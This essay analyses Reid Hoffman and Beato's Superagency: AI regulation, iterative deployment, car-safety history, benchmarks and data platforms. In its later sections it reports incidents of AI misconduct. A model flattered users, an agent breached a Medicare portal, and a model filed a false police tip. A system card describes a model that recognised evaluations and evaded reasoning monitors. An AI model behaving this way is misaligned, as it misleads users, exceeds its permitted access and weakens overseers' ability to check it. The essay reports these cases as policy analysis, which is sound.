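# Reid Hoffman's Superagency on AI regulation, data and innovation as safety

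## What does Superagency ask of people who regulate AI?

*Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* is a book about artificial intelligence by Reid Hoffman, the investor who co-founded the professional network LinkedIn, and Greg Beato, a writer on technology and culture. The eleven-chapter book came out on 28 January 2025. Hoffman and Beato (2025) argue that AI becomes safer when companies release it widely and correct it as people use it, and that rules written before there is evidence to support them do more harm than they prevent.

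Hoffman and Beato use "agency" to mean a person's capacity to make choices and exert influence over his or her own life. On Hoffman's website, they define superagency as the widespread empowerment that follows when millions of people get a breakthrough technology at the same time. Beato explained on the podcast Keen On America that the word does not refer to AI "agents", programs that carry out tasks on their own. Hoffman likes to illustrate superagency with the car. In a January 2025 talk, which the Council on Foreign Relations published as *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*, he observed that a car takes its owner further and also lets a doctor drive to a sick child who cannot travel. This matters for regulation because, if much of the benefit reaches people through other people's use, a rule that delays a release also deprives people who would never have used the product,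 and they are unlikely to know what they missed.

### The four camps and their rules

Hoffman sorts the people who argue about AI into four camps. Doomers think AI could destroy humanity and want to stop it. Gloomers think its arrival is inevitable and mostly bad, bringing lost jobs, disinformation and biased systems, and they favour official oversight. Zoomers expect gains far larger than the harms and want to build as fast as they can. Bloomers, Hoffman's word for his own camp, want AI developed quickly but with attention to risk. Knowledge at Wharton, reporting on a lecture he gave the day before publication, describes them as "driving forward while tapping the brakes". Jorge Arango's (2025) review quotes the book's description of bloomers as "not unconditionally opposed" to regulation. They believe, however, that the quickest way to make AI tools safer is to give them to users with different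 values and intentions.

Hoffman can state the doomers' case well enough. When he was invited at the Council to argue it as if in a school debate, he said that machines with a much faster clock speed would become much more capable than people, and that people, the leading minds so far, have reordered the world to suit themselves. His only reply to this argument was that nobody can be sure superintelligence will arrive.

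The camps draw on two opposed defaults for new technology. The precautionary principle is the rule that governments should restrict a possibly harmful technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s and entered international law in a milder form. The 1992 Rio Declaration says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the opposite default, permissionless innovation, people may build and release a technology without prior approval, and society deals with harms as they appear. Adam Thierer, then a policy analyst at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, made the best-known case for it in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*.

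Iterative deployment means releasing a system in steps, learning from its use, and correcting it before and after each further release. Hoffman takes the term from OpenAI, which released its text generator GPT-2 in successively larger versions during 2019. A company can work this way with or without a regulator's approval at each step, so the method doesn't show whether approval should be required by default. Hoffman and Beato combine it with a permissionless default. The Asia Times reviewer notes that Hoffman worries less about enthusiasts than about people who will accept a technology only when someone has proved it free of risk. Their demand is stricter than anything in the Rio text and much easier to argue against.

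Hoffman objects that precaution ignores the risks of going without AI. In Marketplace's *Superagency explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), he said that only AI could detect a pandemic far worse than COVID-19, analyse it and produce vaccines in time, so that precaution against killer robots raises the danger from disease. He is right that restrictions harm people too, but his example is weaker than he suggests because it assumes that one rule must cover both killer robots and vaccine development. Regulators could limit public release of the most dangerous systems and still let vaccine laboratories use them.

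### Why steer rather than stop

Griscom published the book's introduction in full in *What Could Possibly Go Right?*. The introduction begins its argument with failed predictions. Fifteenth-century critics said that the printing press would spread heresy and misinformation. In 1961 *Time* magazine reported that labour experts expected automation to increase the number of "permanently unemployed", but American unemployment was lower when Hoffman and Beato wrote than it was that year. By the mid-1960s, congressional subcommittees were holding hearings on how mainframe computers might affect privacy and free will. Hoffman and Beato add that optimists did no better, since the flying cars of *The Jetsons* never arrived.

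Superagency argues that banning or even containing a technology is hard within one group, harder within a nation, and nearly hopeless across the world. People form groups to compete as well as to collaborate, and each group is good at presenting its own interest as the general good. More powerful technologies are even harder to stop because the reward for defying restrictions is greater. Other actors "have other futures in mind", and the book holds that if humans can create a technology, they will. It therefore proposes preventing a bad future by building a better one that makes the bad one harder to reach. In practice, that means giving billions of people hands-on access to AI and correcting course as evidence comes in.

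This argument has two weak steps. If nobody can foresee what a technology will do, nobody can foresee that its harms will be correctable. The printing press and the telephone cannot settle the matter, because both turned out well enough to become "mainstays of modern living". Steering also needs some of the coordination that the authors think is impossible. A country that builds AI carefully shapes its own products and perhaps the standards that others copy, but this does not stop a rival from building something reckless.

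The conclusion is also more modest than the rhetoric around it. Hoffman and Beato write that "prohibition or constraint alone is never enough", which many regulators could agree with. That leaves open how much constraint should accompany pushing forward, but Hoffman was more specific about this in person.

### Measure, audit, penalise

Deven Parekh, who chaired the Council on Foreign Relations event, asked Hoffman what he would do if he were in charge of AI regulation. Hoffman said he would first guard against the gravest misuse by rogue states, terrorists and criminals, such as an attack that takes down the power grid. He would monitor most other issues and discuss them with the companies, acting on what happens rather than on everything imaginable. His model was car regulation, which came to require seatbelts over the industry's objections. Meanwhile, he said, each developer should have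 a safety plan and a security plan, and should be able to tell any official who calls which bad outcomes it is trying to prevent, what it has tested and what it has found.

He described a procedure for harms short of catastrophe. The regulator names the harm it wants to prevent and defines how to measure it. Companies then report their measurements, their own auditors check the figures, and penalties follow a published schedule. Later in the session, he suggested that the audits might stay private as long as government investigators could see them. He had corporate accounting in mind, where companies also pay their auditors. His scheme would share a familiar weakness of that arrangement, because auditors have a reason to be lenient with the companies that pay them.

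Hoffman illustrated the idea with footage of terrorist acts on social media. He would charge platforms according to how many people see a clip, rather than prescribe a method such as a fifteen-minute delay on all posts, which he said is a legislator's instinct. If one person sees the clip, the platform owes little or nothing, because one viewing "doesn't really affect society". It owes a fee at 10,000 viewers and another at 100,000. He named no sums, but suppose the platform owes $1 million once 10,000 people have seen a clip and a total of $10 million at 100,000. If one clip a month reaches 100,000 people, the platform owes $120 million a year. It would spend any smaller amount on filters, delays or extra moderators that keep each clip's audience under 10,000, and it would look for the cheapest combination, which it can judge far better than a legislator can.

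A drafter would need to fix a flaw in these same figures. Once a clip has passed 10,000 viewers, the platform has no further financial reason to limit its spread until it nears 100,000. A charge per viewer would give the platform that reason at every audience size.

A more serious problem is that the design assumes somebody can count the harm. That is easy in the book's example, because platforms log views. People Matters' *Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?* raises the worry that people under pressure are handing their critical thinking over to chatbots. That may be a real loss of agency, on the book's own definition, but auditors have no way to measure it. The harm must also be tolerable in small amounts, since the schedule lets the first instances through in order to learn from them and price the rest. This is tolerable when one person views a terrorist video, but may not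 be when a working recipe for a contagious pathogen reaches the wrong hands. A fee also does little to deter a company when the damage exceeds everything it owns.

Hoffman accepts that fees can't cover every case. When the investor Esther Dyson asked him about predatory business models, he replied that regulators should forbid things outright only when they cause "really bad harm at scale", and use warning labels or transparency rules for others, much as with tobacco. He thinks they should look mainly at applications and leave the underlying technology alone, and he would not slow development while society works out what the rules should be. But somebody has to decide which harms to forbid before they happen. This is the hardest judgement in his proposal and the one he explains least, and it takes the kind of foresight that he says in the introduction "experts and regulators" lack.

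### Where Hoffman wants permission after all

Hoffman mostly favors letting developers release products without prior approval. He told the Council that for most software, a body that must approve each product on its own timetable "doesn't work". He is much more cautious about several kinds of AI.

One is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Hoffman spent eleven years on the board of Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, and he called himself a massive advocate of open source. But he argued that while anyone can read open-source code and fix its faults, a file of model weights gives the public no analytic benefit and can be reworked to give advice on making and delivering anthrax. His claim about public benefit is too strong. Outside researchers study the inner workings of open-weight models because they lack that access to closed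 ones. The risk of misuse is a serious reason for restraint, since a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Restraint also conflicts with his claim that rivals will build anyway. He was speaking days after the Chinese company DeepSeek had unsettled the industry with a model that others could run themselves.

Liability is another limit. In *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (Conversations with Tyler, 2023, recorded on 9 May), the economist Tyler Cowen asked who should be liable when a language model helps someone build a bomb. Hoffman proposed an extensive set of safety tests. The model's maker would be responsible for failures the tests cover, and a user who got round the safeguards in a way they don't cover would be responsible for the result. For everyday errors, he held responsible whoever could most easily prevent them. If an assistant books a non-refundable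 holiday in Hawaii without asking, its maker should pay, because it could easily have prevented the mistake. If a customer confirms the booking in confusion, the customer bears the loss.

This rule is workable for known dangers, and it gives developers a reason to pass the tests. They have much less reason to look for dangers outside the tests, where responsibility for harm moves to the user, so the rule depends heavily on who writes the tests and how often they add to them. Cowen asked whether the standard would break down as knowledge of jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards) spread. Hoffman answered that it would be an arms race, as in cybersecurity, and that moving faster would help the defenders.

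Hoffman was most restrictive about software that acts without an owner. He thought every AI should have a person accountable for it. He said society should not necessarily allow autonomous bots to operate, because doing so "currently has uncertain safety factors", and that if someone let a self-evolving bot loose, "We should go capture it or kill it today." This is effectively the precautionary principle, because it restricts software when evidence of safety is missing. His disagreement with the people he calls doomers and gloomers is therefore more about where precaution should begin than about whether it is ever justified.

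### Hoffman's stake in the argument

Hoffman has a large financial and reputational stake in the industry whose regulation he discusses. He lists much of it in the introduction that Griscom published. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after it bought LinkedIn. He gave money to OpenAI at its founding in 2015, led the first investment in its for-profit arm in 2019, and sat on its board from that year until early 2023. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which makes a conversational assistant, and he has backed other AI companies through the venture capital firm Greylock.

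Hoffman has since told Microsoft that he will not stand for re-election to its board. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, gives the date as 2 June 2026 and states that he had no disagreement with management. He remains a director until the annual meeting, which is in December according to *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026). In *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, he told Masters of Scale that he wanted to spend his time on Manas AI, the drug-discovery company he co-founded in January 2025. His interviewer introduced him as an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which were preparing to sell shares to the public. Leaving Microsoft's board therefore does little to reduce his stake in how governments treat AI.

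Hoffman writes in Superagency that some will call his optimism hype and say his roles give him a standing incentive to play down AI's dangers. He answers that he invests because he believes in the technology's benefits, that his involvement has let him see its progress first-hand, and that he stays alert to dangers because he wants AI to succeed. At the Council, he extended this argument to other insiders, warning against excluding industry people from rule-making because "nobody else actually really understands it".

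Reviewers disagree about the book. Arango finds its argument compelling and does not mention Hoffman's investments. The critical reviewers tend to attack Hoffman's outlook rather than his reply about his interests. Kirkus Reviews, in its review *Superagency*, calls permissionless innovation and the book's other remedies "industry-friendly ideas" and finds hasty generalisations and false dichotomies in the case for them. The People Matters reviewer thinks the book reads as if written inside the "Silicon Valley bubble", with little on how AI might concentrate wealth and power. Hoffman's reply answers a charge of insincerity but not one of bias, since a sincere and well-informed person can still be biased. He has acted on that distinction himself. According to GeekWire (2026), he left OpenAI's board in March 2023, citing potential conflicts with his investments at Greylock and his role at Inflection.

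A regulator can judge Hoffman's proposals better by asking who would pay for each one. Developer liability and fees that rise with the harm would cost the companies he has funded money, which is some reason to think these proposals aren't purely self-interested. But his opposition to prior approval would save those companies money, and his caution about open weights would protect the ones that sell access to closed models from a free competitor.

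## Does releasing AI early make it safer?

Hoffman's opposition to prior approval may be right even if it suits his investments. It rests on the claim, which he and Beato call "innovation as safety," that continued development and use of AI produce safety improvements that advance restrictions would prevent.

### The case for early release

The argument is that public use reveals faults that laboratories miss, because developers can test only for failures somebody has thought of, while millions of users bring purposes and mistakes that no test team would invent. Developers have reason to fix these faults, since customers abandon products that let them down and courts may award damages. Each version builds on the fixes to the last, so a system with three years of public use should be safer than one that spent those years under review.

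Hoffman also argues that delay harms people. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he could already foresee a medical assistant on every smartphone that would be better than today's average general practitioner and cost less than $5 an hour to run. He said the suffering until it arrives "is all on us" for not building it sooner.

In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, the permissionless innovation advocate Adam Thierer and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier give a figure for such losses. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass two bills that would have made it easier to deploy driverless cars. Thierer and Frazier call the victims of excessive caution an "invisible graveyard". They accept that the bills would not have prevented every death, but the total gives almost no indication of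 how many they would have prevented. That depends on how many driverless cars companies could have deployed in those years and how safe the early ones were.

The rest of the argument has gaps too. A developer learns nothing from a fault unless someone reports it, and even then may not fix it if the harm falls on other people. That harm can also outweigh the value of what the developer learns.

### Can benchmarks do a regulator's work?

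Hoffman and Beato think benchmarks, the standardised tests used to compare AI systems, already discipline developers without legislation. Developers publish their scores and compete for the top of the rankings, so a public test of accuracy or bias gives them a reason to improve. According to Arango's review, *Superagency*, Hoffman proposes benchmarking as a first step before governments draft new laws. Researchers can write a new test much faster than a legislature can pass a law, and Hoffman's scheme of measured harms and published penalties would need agreed measurements anyway.

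Competition improves whatever the test measures, which may differ from the goal behind it. The *Issues in Science and Technology* article *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* traces this problem to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that people who know how they are assessed start to pursue the measure instead of the goal. Tests also become less useful as models approach the top score. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, dates from the end of 2023, and experts checked one another's questions at considerable expense. A speaker in a discussion published by Epoch AI, a research group, called it impressive that leading models took until the winter of 2025 to reach that point.

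The companies that create AI also play a key role in designing and marketing the tests used to evaluate it, as Abdu and Jacobs point out in an essay on AI evaluations as a tool of government. A company can choose which scores to advertise, and it faces no penalty if it does badly on a safety test but well on a coding test.

The five-star crash rating that buyers see when they compare new cars is something like a benchmark. But a government agency runs the programme, and cars must also meet safety standards. The rating is a good argument for public tests, but not for replacing rules with them.

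### What made cars safer

The car is the book's main example. In show notes for an interview with Hoffman, the podcast Bankless summarises his view that seat belts and anti-lock brakes came from iteration and deployment, and that holding back would not have produced them. We can use official figures to check how far safety improved before and after the federal government took charge of it. The figures up to 1966 come from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2025). The last row is an estimate from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths*.

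| Year | US road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 24.08 | 13,253 |
| 1929 | 14.97 | 29,592 |
| 1961 | 4.92 | 36,285 |
| 1966 | 5.50 | 50,894 |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 36,640 |

The early rates are approximate. For 1923, the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 18.65, while the official table gives 21.02. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

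The table initially seems to support Hoffman and Beato. The death rate fell by 77% between 1921 and 1966, when Congress passed the first general law on the safety of new vehicles, and by 80% between 1966 and 2025. The average annual fall was about 3.2% before the law and 2.7% after it. The earlier period had some regulation, since states licensed drivers and policed the roads, but for most of it the federal government set no rules on how carmakers should protect the people inside their vehicles.

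Two other facts in the same figures fit the book's argument less well. The death rate stopped falling in 1961 and rose by 12% over the next five years, while annual deaths climbed by 40%. A large generation of teenagers began to drive in those years, which may explain part of the rise, but the industry's own corrections were not reversing it. The annual deaths from 1900 to 1965, while the industry was learning, add up to almost 1.5 million. Nobody can say how many of those people an earlier law would have saved, but a defence of learning by use ought to take their deaths into account.

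The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 empowered a federal agency, now NHTSA, to set minimum performance standards for new vehicles. Congress meant the agency to require safety features that manufacturers had no plans to build. Jerry Mashaw of Yale and the lawyer David Harfst trace the agency's history in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017). Until 1974 it mostly wrote standards, against fierce resistance. After defeats in court, it turned to recalling defective cars. When it returned to writing rules around the turn of the century, it mostly required features that manufacturers were already installing.

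Historians disagree about how much credit the law deserves. Lee Vinsel, in his 2019 book *Moving Violations*, argues that regulation has shaped the American car from the beginning and often encouraged innovation by bringing technical experts together to work on a problem. According to the workplace-safety magazine ISHN, the epidemiologist Leon Robertson says that traffic safety measures "averted a public health disaster". Those measures include drink-driving laws and graduated licences for teenagers as well as changes to the car. Mashaw and Harfst are more sceptical, citing the agency's own research as evidence that much of the fall in deaths since 1966 would have happened anyway, for reasons other than safety technology.

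Mashaw and Harfst do not conclude from this that government should have waited for the industry, even though it sounds like support for Hoffman. They think that deferring to carmakers over airbags may have led to deaths. They also find that recalls have no demonstrable effect on overall safety. Recalls are how carmakers correct problems after release, so this finding is a problem for anyone who would rely mainly on correction.

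Seat belts show where the book's argument fails. They were already on sale as an option when Ford ran a safety campaign in 1956, but they didn't become compulsory in new American cars until 1968. They cut a person's chance of dying in a crash by about 45%. An extract from Steven Johnson's *Extra Life*, in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, says that carmakers changed because of Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose 1965 bestseller attacked their designs, not because of crash research. Hoffman acknowledged at the Council that government had to overcome the industry's resistance. Manufacturers had a cheap remedy and evidence from the road, but for years they didn't fit it to every car.

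Electronic stability control, which helps prevent rollovers, fits Hoffman's account better. Companies developed it and began to install it widely before federal rules extended it to the remaining cars. Robertson found 42% fewer deaths in vehicles that had it. The car record therefore supports the claim that use and competition produce safety inventions, but it gives much less support to the claim that companies will adopt them everywhere unless forced to. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the same history, concludes that people who trust the market should now have to explain why this time is different. That seems fair for adoption, but the burden of proof is more evenly shared for invention.

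American car law also takes a middle path between prior approval and waiting for harm. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet binding standards, but they don't need federal approval before selling a model. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) presents this system as a way to serve both safety and innovation.

### Where AI differs from cars

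Society could learn from car accidents because a badly designed car kills a few people at a time and leaves a wreck that investigators can examine. An AI system can fail in ways that leave less room for learning, most obviously by helping someone cause an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose a new system would save 1,000 lives a year, and a year of extra testing would cut the chance of an accident killing 200,000 people from 2% to 1%. Waiting would then lose 1,000 lives but save 2,000 on average. If the testing cut the risk by only a tenth as much, waiting would save 200 lives on average, and early release would be clearly better. The deaths in the invisible graveyard matter, but deciding whether to release early also requires estimating the risk of a rare disaster, which Hoffman says people are bad at.

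A flaw in an AI model reaches every user at once, whereas a faulty car reaches drivers gradually, as dealers sell it. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for everyone overnight, while safer cars take decades to replace older ones. Fast correction is a strong point for Hoffman, though it doesn't hold for open-weight models or for any harm that happens before the fix.

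Consent is a harder problem for Hoffman. When Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI*, suggested that humanity might decide how much pain to accept from a new technology, Hoffman replied that he had never seen that happen. He said that people have a right to offer a product and others have a right to adopt it, and that apart from cases like cigarettes and opioids, "broadly, the market can choose". Buyers consent this way, but other people affected by the product do not. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, relays a version of this complaint about driverless cars on public roads: a drug company could not excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both this argument and the opposing one, based on lives saved, compelling. The comparison is useful because drug trials do go ahead, with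 volunteers and with someone empowered to stop them.

Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked Hoffman at the Council which political institutions he would build to protect the public interest. Rotenberg cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's *Power and Progress*, which argues from examples going back to windmills that innovation does not naturally benefit society broadly. Without such institutions, the book argues, the gains tend to concentrate.

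Hoffman answered that concentrated wealth is older than industry, since there were nobles and peasants before there were factories. He added that products made for billions of people tend to reach everyone in the same form, so Apple's chief executive and an Uber driver carry the same iPhone. He agreed that a problem remained, and proposed public-private partnerships in which companies would build the technology under the kind of audit he had described. But Acemoglu's argument is about inequality in ownership and influence, and the driver and the chief executive differ greatly in how much of Apple they own and how much say they have in what it does next. Audits might reveal a harm, but they don't give the people who suffer it any power over the company.

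### The record of 2025 and 2026

An episode at OpenAI in April 2025 clearly supports Hoffman's view. The company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later admitted that its pre-release tests had not looked specifically for this behaviour. The fault came to light when people used the new version, and OpenAI removed it with one change on its servers.

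Software security has been a bigger test of the argument. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their own software under Project Glasswing. According to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, in the first weeks the model became the first to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, and it helped Glasswing's partners find many thousands of flaws that they rated as high or critical in severity. In June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

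This is iterative deployment, and it appears to have done some good, though it was not a wide release. Anthropic gave defenders a head start by keeping everyone else out, which is roughly what a cautious regulator might have ordered. Hoffman can fairly reply that no regulator ordered it. But a less careful company could have skipped this step.

Repairs have also lagged behind discoveries, and a fix protects people only once someone installs it. In November 2026 *Infosecurity Magazine* reported that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed. Large companies can move faster. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for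 the volume.

Attackers have been learning too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, carried out partly with cheap open models. It also said that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is evidence against general alarm, but also against the idea that defenders automatically keep pace, because the organisations that suffered had not taken existing precautions.

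The incidents involving AI agents raise a different doubt, about how quickly people learn that something has gone wrong. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and according to *Information Age* the government did not hear of it until September. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Both incidents seem to have done little damage. But iterative deployment can fix problems only as fast as feedback arrives, and here it took two or three months to reach the people affected, none of whom had chosen to take part.

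Anthropic found the Philadelphia case and others like it while reviewing its evaluations and internal use, then suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations. These incidents happened because a test with a live connection is already a small release, so a ban on early public release would not have prevented them.

Advance testing also reveals less about how a model will behave in ordinary use if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reported more signs than before that the model could tell when it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This supports Hoffman's argument that real use reveals things that laboratory testing cannot, but it weakens his argument for benchmarks. It also makes a gradual release riskier, because a developer has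 less reason to trust the results that justify each next step.

### What Hoffman said in late 2026

Hoffman's statements give some idea of how this record has affected him. In December 2023 he told a conference that people should pay attention to the risks but that what really mattered was to "not fumble the future" (Fortune, 2023). In an interview published in January 2025, he agreed with President Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley that it was time to ease technology regulation (Fortune, 2025).

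Hoffman is more worried in his essay of 16 September 2026, *AI for All Americans*, where he writes that there is "genuine existential risk" in AI (Hoffman, 2026). He criticises "extreme accelerationists" for believing that speed is safety and that any friction is intolerable. He also applauds a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow advances in the most powerful models, place independent evaluators inside the laboratories and coordinate government safety requirements. He still rejects a moratorium because he thinks it would hand power to hostile countries and less accountable developers.

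Less than three months later, Hoffman sounded closer to his earlier view. *Reid Hoffman predicts a 'cyber hurricane' next year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he told a conference on 7 December, "It's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities." He expected the "cyber hurricane" in 2027 and wanted more computing power to go into defence. He also pointed to attacks in October that had overheated supermarket refrigerators across France. He thought Iran had probably carried them out using open-weight models with their safety limits removed. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it.

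Hoffman's remark about prediction is true but doesn't address Amodei's argument. By Hoffman's own account in September, Amodei wanted time for evaluators and safety requirements, neither of which depends on perfect foresight. Hoffman himself gave a reason for taking that time when he told the December audience that encryption built into chips is slower and harder to fix. If defences take years to replace and attacks improve in months, a slower pace helps the defenders even if forecasts don't improve.

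Hoffman's view on pace has changed mostly in emphasis. He can reject "speed is safety" without contradicting himself, because his own claim always depended on correction as well as speed, and he had wanted protection against the gravest misuse since at least January 2025. His praise for a slowdown was new, but it did not become a lasting theme.

Hoffman has moved further on who should decide. He told Goldman that "we all decide" does not work, but he now writes that Americans are right to demand that AI serve their needs. He would let communities decide whether anyone can build a data centre beside them, and on what terms. The same reasoning would give a say to people whose medical records an AI agent can reach, even if they never use an agent themselves.

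## Can privately run data platforms and rules built into software serve the public?

Hoffman wants communities to have a say over data centres, but the data platforms he and Beato praise mostly give users no vote. The fourth chapter of *Superagency*, "The Triumph of the Private Commons", is about privately owned platforms whose users both contribute to and benefit from a shared stock of information. Google Maps, for example, uses speed data from drivers' phones to forecast traffic, and drivers get better routes in return. LinkedIn, which Hoffman co-founded, similarly depends on members posting their career histories.

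The openly available accounts of this chapter are second-hand. A machine-made summary of *Superagency* and Raybould's *Claude’s summary of the top So Whats*, which an AI model compiled from a reader's highlights, both report that Hoffman and Beato's central comparison likens the use of data to agriculture rather than extraction. Burning a barrel of oil destroys it, but a record of a car journey can improve a traffic forecast today and help a city plan a bus route next year. In return for their data, users get free services that Hoffman and Beato reportedly think are often worth more.

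The comparison to farming holds in that data does not run out. But farms have owners, and users of a privately run data platform, like people who work someone else's land, will probably want to know what share of the proceeds they will get and who can remove them.

### What free services are worth

Economists have tried to measure the users' share. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans to choose between keeping a service and taking money to give it up. In 2017 the median respondent wanted $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, $3,648 for digital maps and $322 for social media. Those choices were hypothetical, but for Facebook the researchers made some real by paying people to stay away for a month, and the median price was about $38.

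At that rate, a year of Facebook was worth roughly $450 to a typical user. Facebook's 2017 revenue was about $84 per user in the United States and Canada, so users got more than five dollars of benefit for every dollar the company took in. The estimate is rough, since $450 for Facebook alone is hard to reconcile with $322 for all social media. Even the lower figure is nearly four times the revenue, which supports the book's claim that users get good value from the exchange.

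The $450 of benefit that users get from Facebook does not show that they could not do better. People would also want a large sum to live without running water, but that does not entitle the water company to write its own rules. A rival with the same network as Facebook that kept half as much data would give users the same benefit and more privacy. Users can't easily find such a rival, because their friends are on Facebook. According to Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Superagency*, the journalist Kashmir Hill tried in 2019 to avoid the five largest American technology companies and found it nearly impossible to function online.

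A later experiment raises doubts about whether social media produces a surplus. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Much of TikTok's apparent value to them seems to come from not being left out. Search and maps probably don't have this problem.

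### Who governs the commons

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, rejects the farming picture. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, Zuboff (2022) describes a "secret massive-scale extraction" of data about human behaviour. Her account puts users closer to the crop than to the farmers, since she says companies collect far more data than a service needs, use the excess to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to other businesses.

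Beato takes the opposite view of the history, arguing on Keen On America that new technology has tended to increase individual power rather than central control, despite long-standing Orwellian fears. The two accounts partly describe different data. People who review a restaurant know what information they are giving and why, but few people know how much of their movements a phone records or who buys that data.

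Amy Kapczynski (2020), in *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, thinks the debate should be about democracy as well as the dignity of individual users. She argues that the law itself helps to build private power over data, for example by letting companies keep what they know as trade secrets. Better consent forms would not change that. Suppose every driver agrees to share location data, and the app then sends thousands of them down a quiet street. However much the drivers benefit, the residents had no part in the agreement, and they may need a public authority to obtain the data and change the routes. Hoffman and Beato's case for free services does not answer this objection.

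The word "commons" suggests that users have some control. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations. She found that the ones that lasted generally let users help make the rules, and that the people who monitored compliance answered to the users. Bollier, a writer on the subject, defines a commons as a community that enforces its own rules with some transparency. Benkler (2013) contrasts such arrangements with ordinary ownership, where one decision maker has all the rights to use the resource, manage it and exclude others. By this standard, Google Maps is private property that the public may use.

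*Superagency* says that privately run data platforms work "very much like Wikipedia", because volunteers enrich them for everyone. But Wikipedia's volunteers also write most of its rules, and its licence lets anybody copy the articles. In 2002, a group of Spanish-speaking contributors feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising, so they copied their work and started a separate encyclopedia. People who have spent years correcting Google Maps can stop contributing, but they can't copy the map to start their own.

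Huq (2022) proposes in *The Public Trust in Data* that states and cities hold residents' personal and location data in trust. Companies could still store and use the data if doing so benefited a broad public, and courts could enforce the limits. This would give residents the influence that the private commons lacks, but it would also give government more power over records of where residents go.

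### Did Europe's data law keep AI out?

The European Union has relied mainly on individual rights. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires a legal ground for using personal data, limits its reuse for new purposes, and lets people see, correct and sometimes delete it. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that its drafters were "literally saying, don't do any of this industry here", so that Europeans would consume AI without building it. He compared the EU to the referee in a football match between America and China, and said the referee never wins.

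Research on the GDPR supports part of Hoffman's complaint. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, found that European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms two years after the law took effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites at first used fewer outside technology suppliers, and that Google gained share among those that remained. The law seems to have helped Google, at least for a time, although critics of big platforms had welcomed it.

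These losses are serious, though storing less personal data was also one of the law's aims. None of the three studies measures AI development. Hoffman's "any" is too strong, since Mistral, founded in Paris five years after the law took effect, builds large language models there. In December 2024 the EU's data protection board said that developers may sometimes train models on personal data without consent, if they have a legitimate interest and respect people's rights. Europe also had fewer large internet companies than America long before 2018, so the GDPR can explain only part of the gap.

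### The sale of Character.AI's chats

The private commons faced a harder test in October 2026, when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Its users hold role-playing conversations with chatbots, sometimes for months. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) notes that the company keeps every exchange on its servers. In bankruptcy, those conversations became an asset that could be sold to pay creditors.

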